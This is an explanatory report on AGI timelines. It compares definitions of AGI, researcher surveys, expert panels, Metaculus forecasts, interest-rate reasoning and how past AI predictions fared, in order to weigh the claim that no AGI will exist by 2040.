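# Forecasting when AGI will arrive, and how far "no AGI by 2040" can be defended

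## What is being forecast: definitions of AGI and three versions of the claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all mental work about as well as skilled people do. OpenAI and several other companies aim to build it, and researchers, economists and professional forecasters have tried for years to estimate when someone will succeed. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers on the question since 2016. Metaculus, a website where the public makes predictions, has run a question on it since 2020. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, builds mathematical models of the path to AGI. The resulting estimates range from 2027 to the second half of the century and beyond.

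Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving, and some comes from people using "AGI" to mean different things. The claim "no AGI by 2040" means here that no AGI exists on 31 December 2040. It can look nearly certain or nearly impossible to defend depending on what counts as AGI, and whoever makes the claim also has to say how sure they are.

### A timeline is a probability for each year

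People who work on AI often use "timeline" to mean the year in which someone expects AGI, and IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains the word that way. Careful forecasters use it to mean a set of probabilities, one for each future year and one for "never".

A forecaster might think AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in 2027 and, if it has not yet arrived, a 5% chance in each later year. Statisticians call this annual chance the hazard rate. The chance that AGI has not arrived is then 95% at the end of 2027, 0.95 × 0.95 or about 90% at the end of 2028, and 0.95^14 or about 49% at the end of 2040, after fourteen years. The cumulative probability is the chance that AGI has arrived by a given date, which is about 51% for the end of 2040. The median is the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which for this forecaster is 2040.

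Doubling the annual chance to 10% brings the median forward to 2033, but still leaves about a 23% chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2040. A listener who hears "my median is 2033" may well conclude, wrongly, that the speaker has ruled out a 2040 without AGI.

Real timelines are less smooth than this, and most have a long tail on the late side. In August 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. A quarter of the probability lay before January 2026 and a quarter after June 2030, so the later quartile was more than twice as far from the median as the earlier one. Forecasters gave 2.3% to dates after 2200. Surveys build such curves from very few answers per person. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability,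 fitted a smooth curve to them and averaged everyone's curves. This average hides how far apart the individuals are, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* also shows the range containing the middle half of the individual curves.

Published timelines often also carry a condition that readers easily miss. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, an even chance that it happens by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050, though this is rough because the two medians may come from different people. Other conditions concern the state of the world. AI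 Impacts tells its respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. "No AGI by 2040" has no such condition, so it would also come true if a war or a treaty stopped companies from building AGI.

### The events, from easier to harder

The easiest target that forecasters commonly ask about is Metaculus's "weakly general AI". Metaculus first ran the question under the grander title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the criteria date from 2020. One piece of software has to pass four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person could complete easily:

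- hold a conversation well enough to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell a machine from a human;
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd sentences, where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
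- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The software must also be a single system that can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, so four separate programs in one package would fail. The criteria don't require a robot, limit the price, or require that anyone use the system. A public demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developers is enough. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

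Metaculus's "first general AI system" is much harder to achieve. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* lists the same criteria. The system must pass a two-hour conversation, with images and audio allowed, in which judges try to identify it as a machine. It must answer exam questions across many subjects with 90% average accuracy and at least 75% in each subject. (The February 2026 copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has only the 90% average, so this requirement has been loosened slightly.) It must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Given suitable robot hands, it must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from written instructions, and one success is enough. Again, there is no cost limit, and nobody has to be using the system. None of the criteria test whether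 it can carry out a month-long project or hold a job.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts the arrival of a narrower skill with larger consequences, that of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). AI reaches this milestone roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the world's best human team without AI. The definition covers one profession and no physical work. It sets no explicit price limit, though a company making that choice would surely consider the cost. An SAR could exist inside a single laboratory for months before the public learned of it.

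The same group places top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) after SAR. TED-AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could therefore automate all white-collar work. Like SAR, it is defined by capability, and the definition neither requires robots nor sets a price limit. Some writers treat the two milestones as almost one event. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argues that a company with an SAR would use it to build better AI and so reach TED-AI quickly. Others doubt that TED-AI would follow so fast. The gap matters for 2040 because TED-AI comes close to AGI in the ordinary sense, while SAR alone does not.

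Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the research institute Epoch AI, prefers an economic event. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) forecasts the full automation of remote work, meaning every job a person could do from home, and leaves out physical work. Erdil sets no cost limit, but he measures the distance left by asking when yearly revenue from AI would reach something like $20 trillion, his rough figure for what the world pays people to do such jobs. His event therefore requires AI to be in actual use, since a system in a laboratory earns no revenue.

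The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has the most carefully specified definition. Other accounts of it vary, so this report uses the institute's wording. AGI is a commercially available AI system that can outperform the "90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", at the standard of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The definition again excludes physical work, but this one also sets an explicit cost limit. The system must be on sale, but it need not have replaced any workers. A footnote in the institute's post gives a second version, in which AGI must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version sets a stricter human standard but a looser task requirement.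 The panelists are also forecasting their own future opinion, because the date they predict is when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists.

The AI Impacts survey sets a higher bar by including physical work such as plumbing and surgery. Its high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding tasks like jury service that depend on being human. The machines must cost less than people, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute would let them cost five times as much. Respondents are told to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive while almost everyone still has a job. The survey's other milestone, full automation of labour, comes when all occupations are fully automatable in this sense. The two definitions describe nearly the same event, but researchers date them decades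 apart, a gap that Grace and colleagues could not explain and that the next section discusses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, blurs the terms further by defining HLMI as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than the survey's.

The most demanding definition of AGI in wide circulation comes from an essay contest that the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy ran in 2023. The organisers defined AGI as something like AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took this to mean that such systems, including robots, must already be in large-scale use by the deadline at under $25 an hour. Under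 their reading, self-driving vehicles that automate every driving job would not be enough on their own, nor would language models that read and write as well as people, or superhuman AGI that is too expensive to use widely.

The last event to forecast is AI multiplying economic growth. This depends on the whole economy, because machines have to be in use in factories, chip plants and offices, and they have to be cheap enough for businesses to want them. Erdil expects "explosive" growth only after AI has automated most of the economy, because he thinks growth accelerates when the output of that automation is reinvested in more chips, more capital and better methods. He doesn't specify what growth rate counts as explosive, so a forecaster who wants a testable prediction has to choose one.

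| Event | Who asks | Physical work? | Cost limit? | Capability or use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | No | No | One public demonstration or credible claim |
| First general AI system | Manifold, copying Metaculus | Yes, one model car | No | One public demonstration or credible claim |
| SAR | Lifland and colleagues | No | None stated | Capability, perhaps inside one company |
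| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues | No | None stated | Capability |
| Full automation of remote work | Erdil | No | None stated | Use, measured by revenue |
| AGI, expert panel | Forecasting Research Institute | No | Five times human labour | Commercially available |
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Yes | Cheaper than humans | Capability |
| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | Yes | Cheaper than humans | Capability |
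| Transformative AGI | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Yes | Under $25 an hour | Use at scale |
| AI that multiplies growth | Erdil | Yes | Implied | Use across the economy |

### How the choice of definition changes the answer

The order in the table is only approximate, because a system can meet a "harder" definition and miss an "easier" one. Imagine a program on sale in 2038 that does the desk work of accountants, lawyers and engineers better than 95% of the people in those professions, on nearly every task, but costs three times their wage. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel should call it AGI. It is not HLMI, because it costs more than people and cannot do physical work. It also fails Metaculus's "first general AI" question, because it lacks the robotic skills to build the model car. Now imagine a different system that chats convincingly for two hours, builds the car, and passes the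 exams and the coding test, but loses track of any assignment that lasts longer than a day. It would meet Metaculus's definition but not Erdil's, because it could not replace remote workers.

People could agree on everything machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived by 2040. A similar disagreement is already under way. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and around the start of 2026 the writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met that definition or was basically AGI. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed and concluded that people should state clearer milestones. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's GPT-6 Astra model might open the age of AGI, according to a Bloomberg column that Insider.gr summarised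 in Greek. A month later the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists, which the poll defined only as handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The sample is small, but "no AGI by 2040" is already false if the definition is loose enough.

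A rough calculation with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures illustrates how much the definition of AGI can affect a forecast. They reach a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 by multiplying ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Three of the ten are there mainly because their definition includes cost, robots and mass deployment: that AGI runs for under $25 an hour (16%), that cheap and capable robots exist in quantity (60%), and that industry massively expands its output of chips and power (46%). Without those three, the remaining seven multiply to about 9%, more than twenty times higher, with no change of view about the underlying science. The comparison is crude because they chose the other probabilities assuming that these three steps had succeeded.

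Whether AGI is defined by what AI can do or by how widely it is used can alone move a forecast by a decade. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It separately forecasts the "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do those jobs and AI that actually does half of them. During that gap, companies have to release the system, regulators have to allow it and employers have to fit it to their work. The post gives a 50% chance that this takes less than ten years. Adding the two medians puts widespread use roughly in the mid-2040s. The same person can therefore expect AGI well before 2040 and still expect most office workers to have jobs that year.

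From here on, "AGI" without a further label has the meaning given in the opening sentence. That definition covers only mental work, concerns what AI can do whether or not anyone has adopted it, and sets no fixed price. The Forecasting Research Institute's event is the closest of those above, but it adds a price cap and requires commercial release. The date in a forecast of any other event has to be adjusted before it can be used to assess the 2040 claim, and the direction of the adjustment is usually clear. A date for weakly general AI is too early for AGI, and a date for HLMI is too late if robots lag behind software.

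### Three versions of "no AGI by 2040"

People who say "there will be no AGI by 2040" can mean three claims of different strength. The weak version is that the chance of no AGI by the end of 2040 is at least 10 to 20%, enough that nobody should plan as if AGI by then were certain. The middle version is that the chance is about even. The strong version is that it is 90% or more, which is what people usually mean when they dismiss AGI as something only their grandchildren will see.

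Each version implies an annual chance. If that chance is the same in each of the fourteen years from 2027 to 2040, the arithmetic from the earlier example runs backwards:

| Version | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2040 | Constant annual chance of AGI that gives this result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least 10 to 20% | At most about 15% (for the 10% figure) or 11% (for 20%) |
| Middle | About 50% | About 5% |
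| Strong | At least 90% | At most about 0.75% |

The strong version, in the last row, requires believing that AGI has less than a 1% chance of arriving in an average year, during a period when companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. It also requires good reason to think that none of the proposed fast routes to AGI will work, including AI speeding up its own development. Defending the weak version only requires showing that the arguments for early AGI leave a modest amount of room for error. Refuting it would require justifying more than 80 or 90% confidence that AGI will arrive by 2040.

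Existing forecasts differ in which of the three versions they support. Linear interpolation between the blog's 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 gives a little over a one-in-three chance of no AGI by 2040, which is enough for the weak version but not the middle one. In April 2025, Erdil gave full automation of remote work a 30% chance within ten years and put his median at about twenty years. The same method gives roughly a 60% chance that it won't happen by 2040, slightly more than the middle version requires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast easily supports the strong version, but for their own very demanding event. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts, in which SAR probably arrives in 2027, make even the weak version hard to defend unless governments or companies slow AI development.

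The date of AGI matters because people are now making plans that would work with one date and fail with another. A government that expects AGI in the 2050s can regulate it like any new industry and spend twenty years training inspectors, but one that expects it in 2028 cannot. The estimated date also sets how long developers and regulators have to solve the safety problems, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio notes in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Serious forecasters now disagree by decades: Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR in 2027, the AI Impacts survey has a median of 2042 for HLMI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give 2050 for AGI if it comes this century. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but not the most likely outcome, considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it has no fallback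 in case things take longer.

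## Reading surveys, forecasting panels and markets

AGI forecasts come from quite different groups. AI Impacts emails researchers who publish at academic conferences, the Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel, and Metaculus accepts forecasts from anyone who signs up. Company heads give dates in interviews, and some economists try to infer a date from bond prices. With some work, each approach yields a probability that no AGI exists at the end of 2040, and these range from a few percent to nearly 90%.

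### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts published the latest round of the longest-running survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The researchers answered in December 2024, so their answers were more than 18 months old at publication. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of six leading outlets for AI research. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio.

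A 10% response rate raises the concern that only people with strong views responded. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, addresses this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with evidence from the 2023 round, when 15% took part. She notes that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get about 10%. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid participants, and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. The biases that the group could measure were small. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected human-level machines earlier, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

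A more worrying gap is that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since these companies publish less and less at the six outlets. These researchers also seem to think differently from academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from universities such as Stanford. The academics were more sceptical that AI would set off explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure that difference, but they suggest that a sample with too few company researchers gives later forecasts than a representative one would. Company researchers may know more, since they see models before release, but they may also have joined these companies because they already believed AGI was near.

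AI Impacts asks about dates in two forms and assigns each respondent to one of them at random. In the fixed-years form, people give the chance that a milestone will arrive within a stated number of years. In the fixed-probabilities form, they name the year by which the chance reaches a stated level, such as 50%. The two forms produced different curves in earlier rounds, although a person with a settled view should give the same curve either way, so AI Impacts keeps both forms and combines the results.

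The choice of milestone matters far more than the choice of form. HLMI concerns every task and full automation of labour every occupation. These are the years in which the combined forecast reached 50%:

| Year of answers | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Much later | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
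| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The two dates ought to be nearly identical, because an occupation is a set of tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since both questions are about feasibility. Differences between respondents can't explain it either, since AI Impacts decides at random who sees which question. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a post in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz mocked the 2023 version of this result by asking whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people, including AI research, to go unused for two generations.

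AI Impacts suspects that wording explains some of the difference. One plausible guess is that "every task" makes people think of short, well-specified problems that AI already handles, while "all occupations" makes them think of the last job that could be automated, perhaps a surgeon's or a nursery teacher's. If so, the two numbers are not considered forecasts of the same event. The gap has nearly halved since 2022, which might mean that researchers are thinking the question through, or only that both dates are getting closer to the present.

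News reports nearly always quote the HLMI date alone. Grace acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that the headline "biasedly" leaves out the full-automation answers. Including them changes the forecast for 2040 considerably. An HLMI median of 2042 puts the chance of no HLMI by the end of 2040 slightly above 50%, which is the middle version of the claim. The full-automation answers come close to the strong version, since researchers in 2023 gave only a 10% chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2037. Weighting the two wordings equally gives roughly a 70% chance that neither milestone arrives by 2040. These chances of no arrival by 2040 are too high for AGI as this report uses the term, because both milestones also require machines to do physical work.

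### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has a wider membership than AI Impacts' sample. Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, and the institute polls superforecasters alongside them. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked them when AGI would arrive.

In the full results, the experts gave an 80% chance of AGI this century. Assuming it does arrive this century, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

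The experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and therefore more than a 60% chance of no AGI by 2040. Their lower quartile implies a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), and a straight line between the 2039 and 2050 figures gives about 22% by 2040. That leaves roughly a 78% chance of no AGI, which falls between the middle and strong versions of the claim and corresponds to an annual chance of AGI of a little under 2%. The superforecasters' answers give a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, so they also imply more than a 60% chance of no AGI by 2040.

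Multiplying a panel's median answers can give a figure far from its median forecast. Suppose three panel members put the chance of AGI this century at 40%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it arrives by 2040, if it arrives this century, at 25%, 60% and 10% respectively. The two medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the members' individual forecasts for AGI by 2040 are 10%, 48% and 9.5%, and the median of those is 10%, half the product of the medians.

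Averages can differ from medians by even more. If the three conditional chances were 10%, 25% and 80%, so that the member most confident of AGI also expected it soonest, the members' chances by 2040 would be 4%, 20% and 76%. The median would again be 20%, but the average would be 33%. Someone who thinks every panelist is equally likely to be right should use the average, which the institute's summary doesn't report.

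Panelists differ a lot. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The panel was also asked whether, by 2040, AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that one quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%.

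The wording of the AGI question adds another complication, because it depends on a majority of the panelists agreeing that AGI exists, which might happen years after AGI arrives. If 60% of the panel would accept the evidence at once and 40% never would, there is no delay. If most members want to see AI doing the jobs first, the date the institute reports is later than the date of AGI. In 2025 the institute described a similar prediction about the panel's future opinion as an ordinary probability, and corrected its report after readers objected.

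Another question in the same wave gives a rough check on the 22% derived above. The institute asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale where agriculture ranks as level 9 and the rise of humans as level 10. Experts on average gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or 35% together. AGI that existed only in a few expensive installations in 2040 wouldn't reach those levels, and AI could conceivably have an effect as large as agriculture's without meeting the AGI definition. Still, the 35% is noticeably higher than the 22%, probably in part because it is an average while the 22% comes from medians. The experts seem to think AI is somewhat more likely to transform society by 2040 than their AGI dates suggest.

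### Metaculus and polls of enthusiasts

Metaculus forecasters expect the events they are asked about much sooner, partly because those events are easier to achieve. Their August 2025 forecast for weakly general AI put 25% of the probability after June 2030 and 2.3% after 2200, so the probability after 2040 was between 2.3% and 25%. The weak version of "no AGI by 2040" would hold even for this easy event if the probability were 25%, but would fail if it were 2.3%.

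Some of that late probability may have little to do with intelligence. A forecaster may reasonably doubt that any developer will bother to keep SAT exams out of the training data and run one system through all four tests. Metaculus's harder question, which includes assembling a model car, should leave more probability after 2040, but some of the extra would reflect doubts about robot hands. Both curves therefore need adjusting to give a forecast for AGI, which should come later than the weak question implies because AGI is harder, and perhaps earlier than the harder question implies because AGI needs no hands.

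Polls of people who work on AI risk also give early dates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. These people have often thought about the question for longer than the researchers AI Impacts surveys. But people who attend such a summit are more likely to think AGI may be close, and they share many of the same arguments, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than if 59 people had reached the same view independently.

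The Cybernews poll of October 2026 shows how badly a loose definition can mislead. Besides the 22.3% who said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, Playtech.ro reports. In total, 66% thought AGI was already here or would arrive by about 2031. Yet 52.4% of respondents also said that reaching AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents gave both answers. A few of them may expect a breakthrough very soon, but some probably had different things in mind when they answered the two questions. The 66% share of respondents also doesn't translate into a 66% probability.

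### Dates from company leaders

The heads of AI companies give some of the shortest timelines. In late 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, estimated that AGI would arrive in 2028 or 2029. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%. Legg uses that term for, roughly, an AI that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can do, which is well short of matching skilled people in every profession. Hassabis has usually defined AGI more demandingly, to include the ability to come up with new scientific ideas.

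These dates are far earlier than those most outside experts give. Murphy and colleagues noted in 2025 that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

Leaders of AI companies have reasons to give early dates. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars for data centres will raise money more easily if investors think AGI is three years away rather than thirty. Early dates also help to recruit staff and get governments' attention. But leaders see the results of training runs months before the public does, and they lose some credibility if they repeatedly predict AGI within a few years and are wrong. Their dates are therefore evidence that people with inside information see rapid progress, but weaker evidence about when that progress will reach AGI.

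Readers can also infer little about 2040 from a single date. Suppose Hassabis thinks there is a 60% chance that current methods lead to AGI around 2028 or 2029 and a 40% chance that they stall for decades. He could fairly give 2028 or 2029 as his forecast and still comfortably accept the weak version of the claim. It would be more useful here to ask leaders how likely they think it is that there will be no AGI by 2040, but interviewers seldom do.

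### What interest rates can reveal

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using interest rates to infer when investors expect AGI. They argued that long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) should be high if investors expect AGI soon. In early 2023 they concluded that rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within thirty years.

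The argument starts from a standard formula in economics:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ (rho) measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, including the chance that they won't be alive later. The term γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and may want to borrow, so lenders can charge more. If people expect AGI to make the economy grow very fast, g rises and so does r. If they think AGI may kill everyone, ρ rises because they have less reason to save, and r rises too. The equation therefore predicts higher real interest rates whether people expect AGI to turn out well or badly.

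If, for example, ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and ordinary growth is 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone were sure that AGI would arrive in ten years and raise growth to 10% a year from then on, a thirty-year bond should yield 3% for the first ten years and 11% for the next twenty, or about 8.3% on average. A rise of that size would be obvious in government bond yields.

Yields rise far less if investors are unsure whether AGI is coming, because a bond's price reflects the average of what its payment is worth in each possible future, and a payment is worth least in the futures where everyone is rich. With the same numbers, a 50% chance of AGI in ten years gives a thirty-year yield of about 4.7%, and a 25% chance gives about 3.7%. Changes in government borrowing or in the demand for safe assets can move real yields by that much, so it would be hard to tell a 25% chance from none. Low rates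 are decent evidence that investors aren't confident of AGI by the mid-2030s, but they can't distinguish the weak version of "no AGI by 2040" from the strong one.

The theory also has gaps. The formula uses the growth that investors expect in their own consumption, and AGI might enrich a few shareholders while many workers fear for their wages. Worried workers save more, which pushes interest rates down. Some people might also save more to buy shares in AI companies before AGI arrives. Timing is another difficulty because the formula depends on growth, and AGI that existed in 2035 but took fifteen years to spread through the economy would hardly affect growth before 2050.

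High interest rates are no easier to interpret than low ones. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which can raise rates whether or not the data centres ever produce AGI. A fall in savings would also raise rates.

Investors could also be wrong. A trader who was sure of AGI could bet on higher rates by selling long-term bonds short, and if enough traders did this, rates would rise to the right level. But the bet may take years to pay off, and lenders can force the trader to close it early if prices move the wrong way. It is also not very attractive, because it pays out just when everyone is becoming rich or is about to die. Someone with a short timeline might prefer to buy shares in chip makers, and that belief would then not show up in bond prices.

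### How much weight each source deserves

These are the main results with the chance each implies of no AGI, or no equivalent event, by the end of 2040:

| Who answered | When | Event | 50% year | Implied chance of none by end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | Slightly over 50% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 | Close to 90% |
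| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI, by panel agreement | 2050, if this century | About 78% |
| Superforecasters (same panel) | April–May 2026 | AGI, by panel agreement | 2047, if this century | Over 60% |
| Metaculus users | August 2025 | Weakly general AI | 2027 | 2% to 25% |
| Safety summit attendees | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 | Under 50% |

Most of the spread in dates comes from who answered and which event they had in mind. The groups with the least stake in AI being close, such as economists on the panel and academics who never planned to build AGI, give later dates. People who have chosen to work on AGI, or on its dangers, give earlier ones. No group is neutral, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about their own field, which would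 mean that the 2042 date is too early. Including the missing company researchers would move the date earlier, and there is no good way to say which effect is larger.

The age of the answers is easier to correct for, at least in direction. Every answer in the table predates November 2026, when many forecasters shortened their timelines sharply, and the AI Impacts answers are nearly two years older still. Researchers' median date for HLMI moved five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024. At that pace, a survey in November 2026 would give a median of about 2034, and the chance of no HLMI by 2040 would drop well below 50%. But between 2016 and 2022 the median moved by only two years over six years, and at that slower pace it would now be about 2041. Nobody knows which pace applies, since AI Impacts hasn't published a later round.

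The institute's panel is more recent, but part of its survey dated quickly. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled human about 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Yet experts don't seem to revise their long-term views as quickly as AI improves. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their average forecast of AI's effect by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level scale, while the superforecasters went from 7.50 to 7.89. If the panel reacted with similar caution to the events of November 2026, its probability of no AGI by 2040 would fall somewhat from 78% but probably stay above 50%.

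For the 2040 question, the institute's panel deserves the most weight among these sources. Its definition is closest to what most people mean by AGI, its members come from several professions, and its answers include a date very near 2040. The AI Impacts survey is better for tracking how forecasts change, because its questions have stayed nearly identical since 2016, but AI Impacts advises treating its forecasts as rough estimates. The panel and the survey respondents are both predicting an event that has never happened, so the best available test of their judgement is how well they and similar forecasters did on earlier questions about AI.

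## Checking how past forecasts turned out

For half a century, the best-known predictions about AI came true late or not at all, but since about 2022 most forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do, at least on tests.

### Predictions that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Twenty years later the most successful AI products were expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to narrow jobs such as checking computer orders. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI to look for a pattern, and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. A date in that range is near enough to attract interest, but few people will remember to check it.

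Past failures don't show that AGI forecasts are worthless. Because AGI has not arrived, every forecast of it whose date has passed has failed, however good the forecaster. By 1902, every forecast of powered flight whose date had passed had also failed, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The early failures do show that confident experts in the 1960s badly misjudged how hard the problem was.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for HLMI was 45 years ahead in 2016 and about 17 years ahead in December 2024, so the forecast date has moved earlier. If AGI were always forecast to be twenty years away, the date would move one year later every year. A sceptic could fairly reply that 17 years is inside Armstrong and Sotala's range.

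In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton had claimed both that software would read scans better and that the profession would therefore shrink, and the headcount tests only the second claim. Better software might not shrink the profession, because radiologists also choose which scan to do, compare it with the patient's history and answer for mistakes.

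Driverless cars were late for a different reason. They could handle ordinary roads early on, but engineers then spent about a decade on rare and dangerous situations. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. If AGI met the same kind of delay, an impressive demonstration in 2030 could still leave it in doubt whether AGI would arrive by the end of 2040.

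Company leaders have continued to name dates that are too early. The AI Forecast Ledger lists three of their forecasts as missed: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Only one of the site's five settled forecasts came true, but this is a poor guide to forecasters in general, since the site picks the most prominent predictions and uses two AI models to check its verdicts. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own year-ahead predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025.

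### Predictions that came too late

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his and other people's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. In his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. The leaders weren't far off, since what they promised in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

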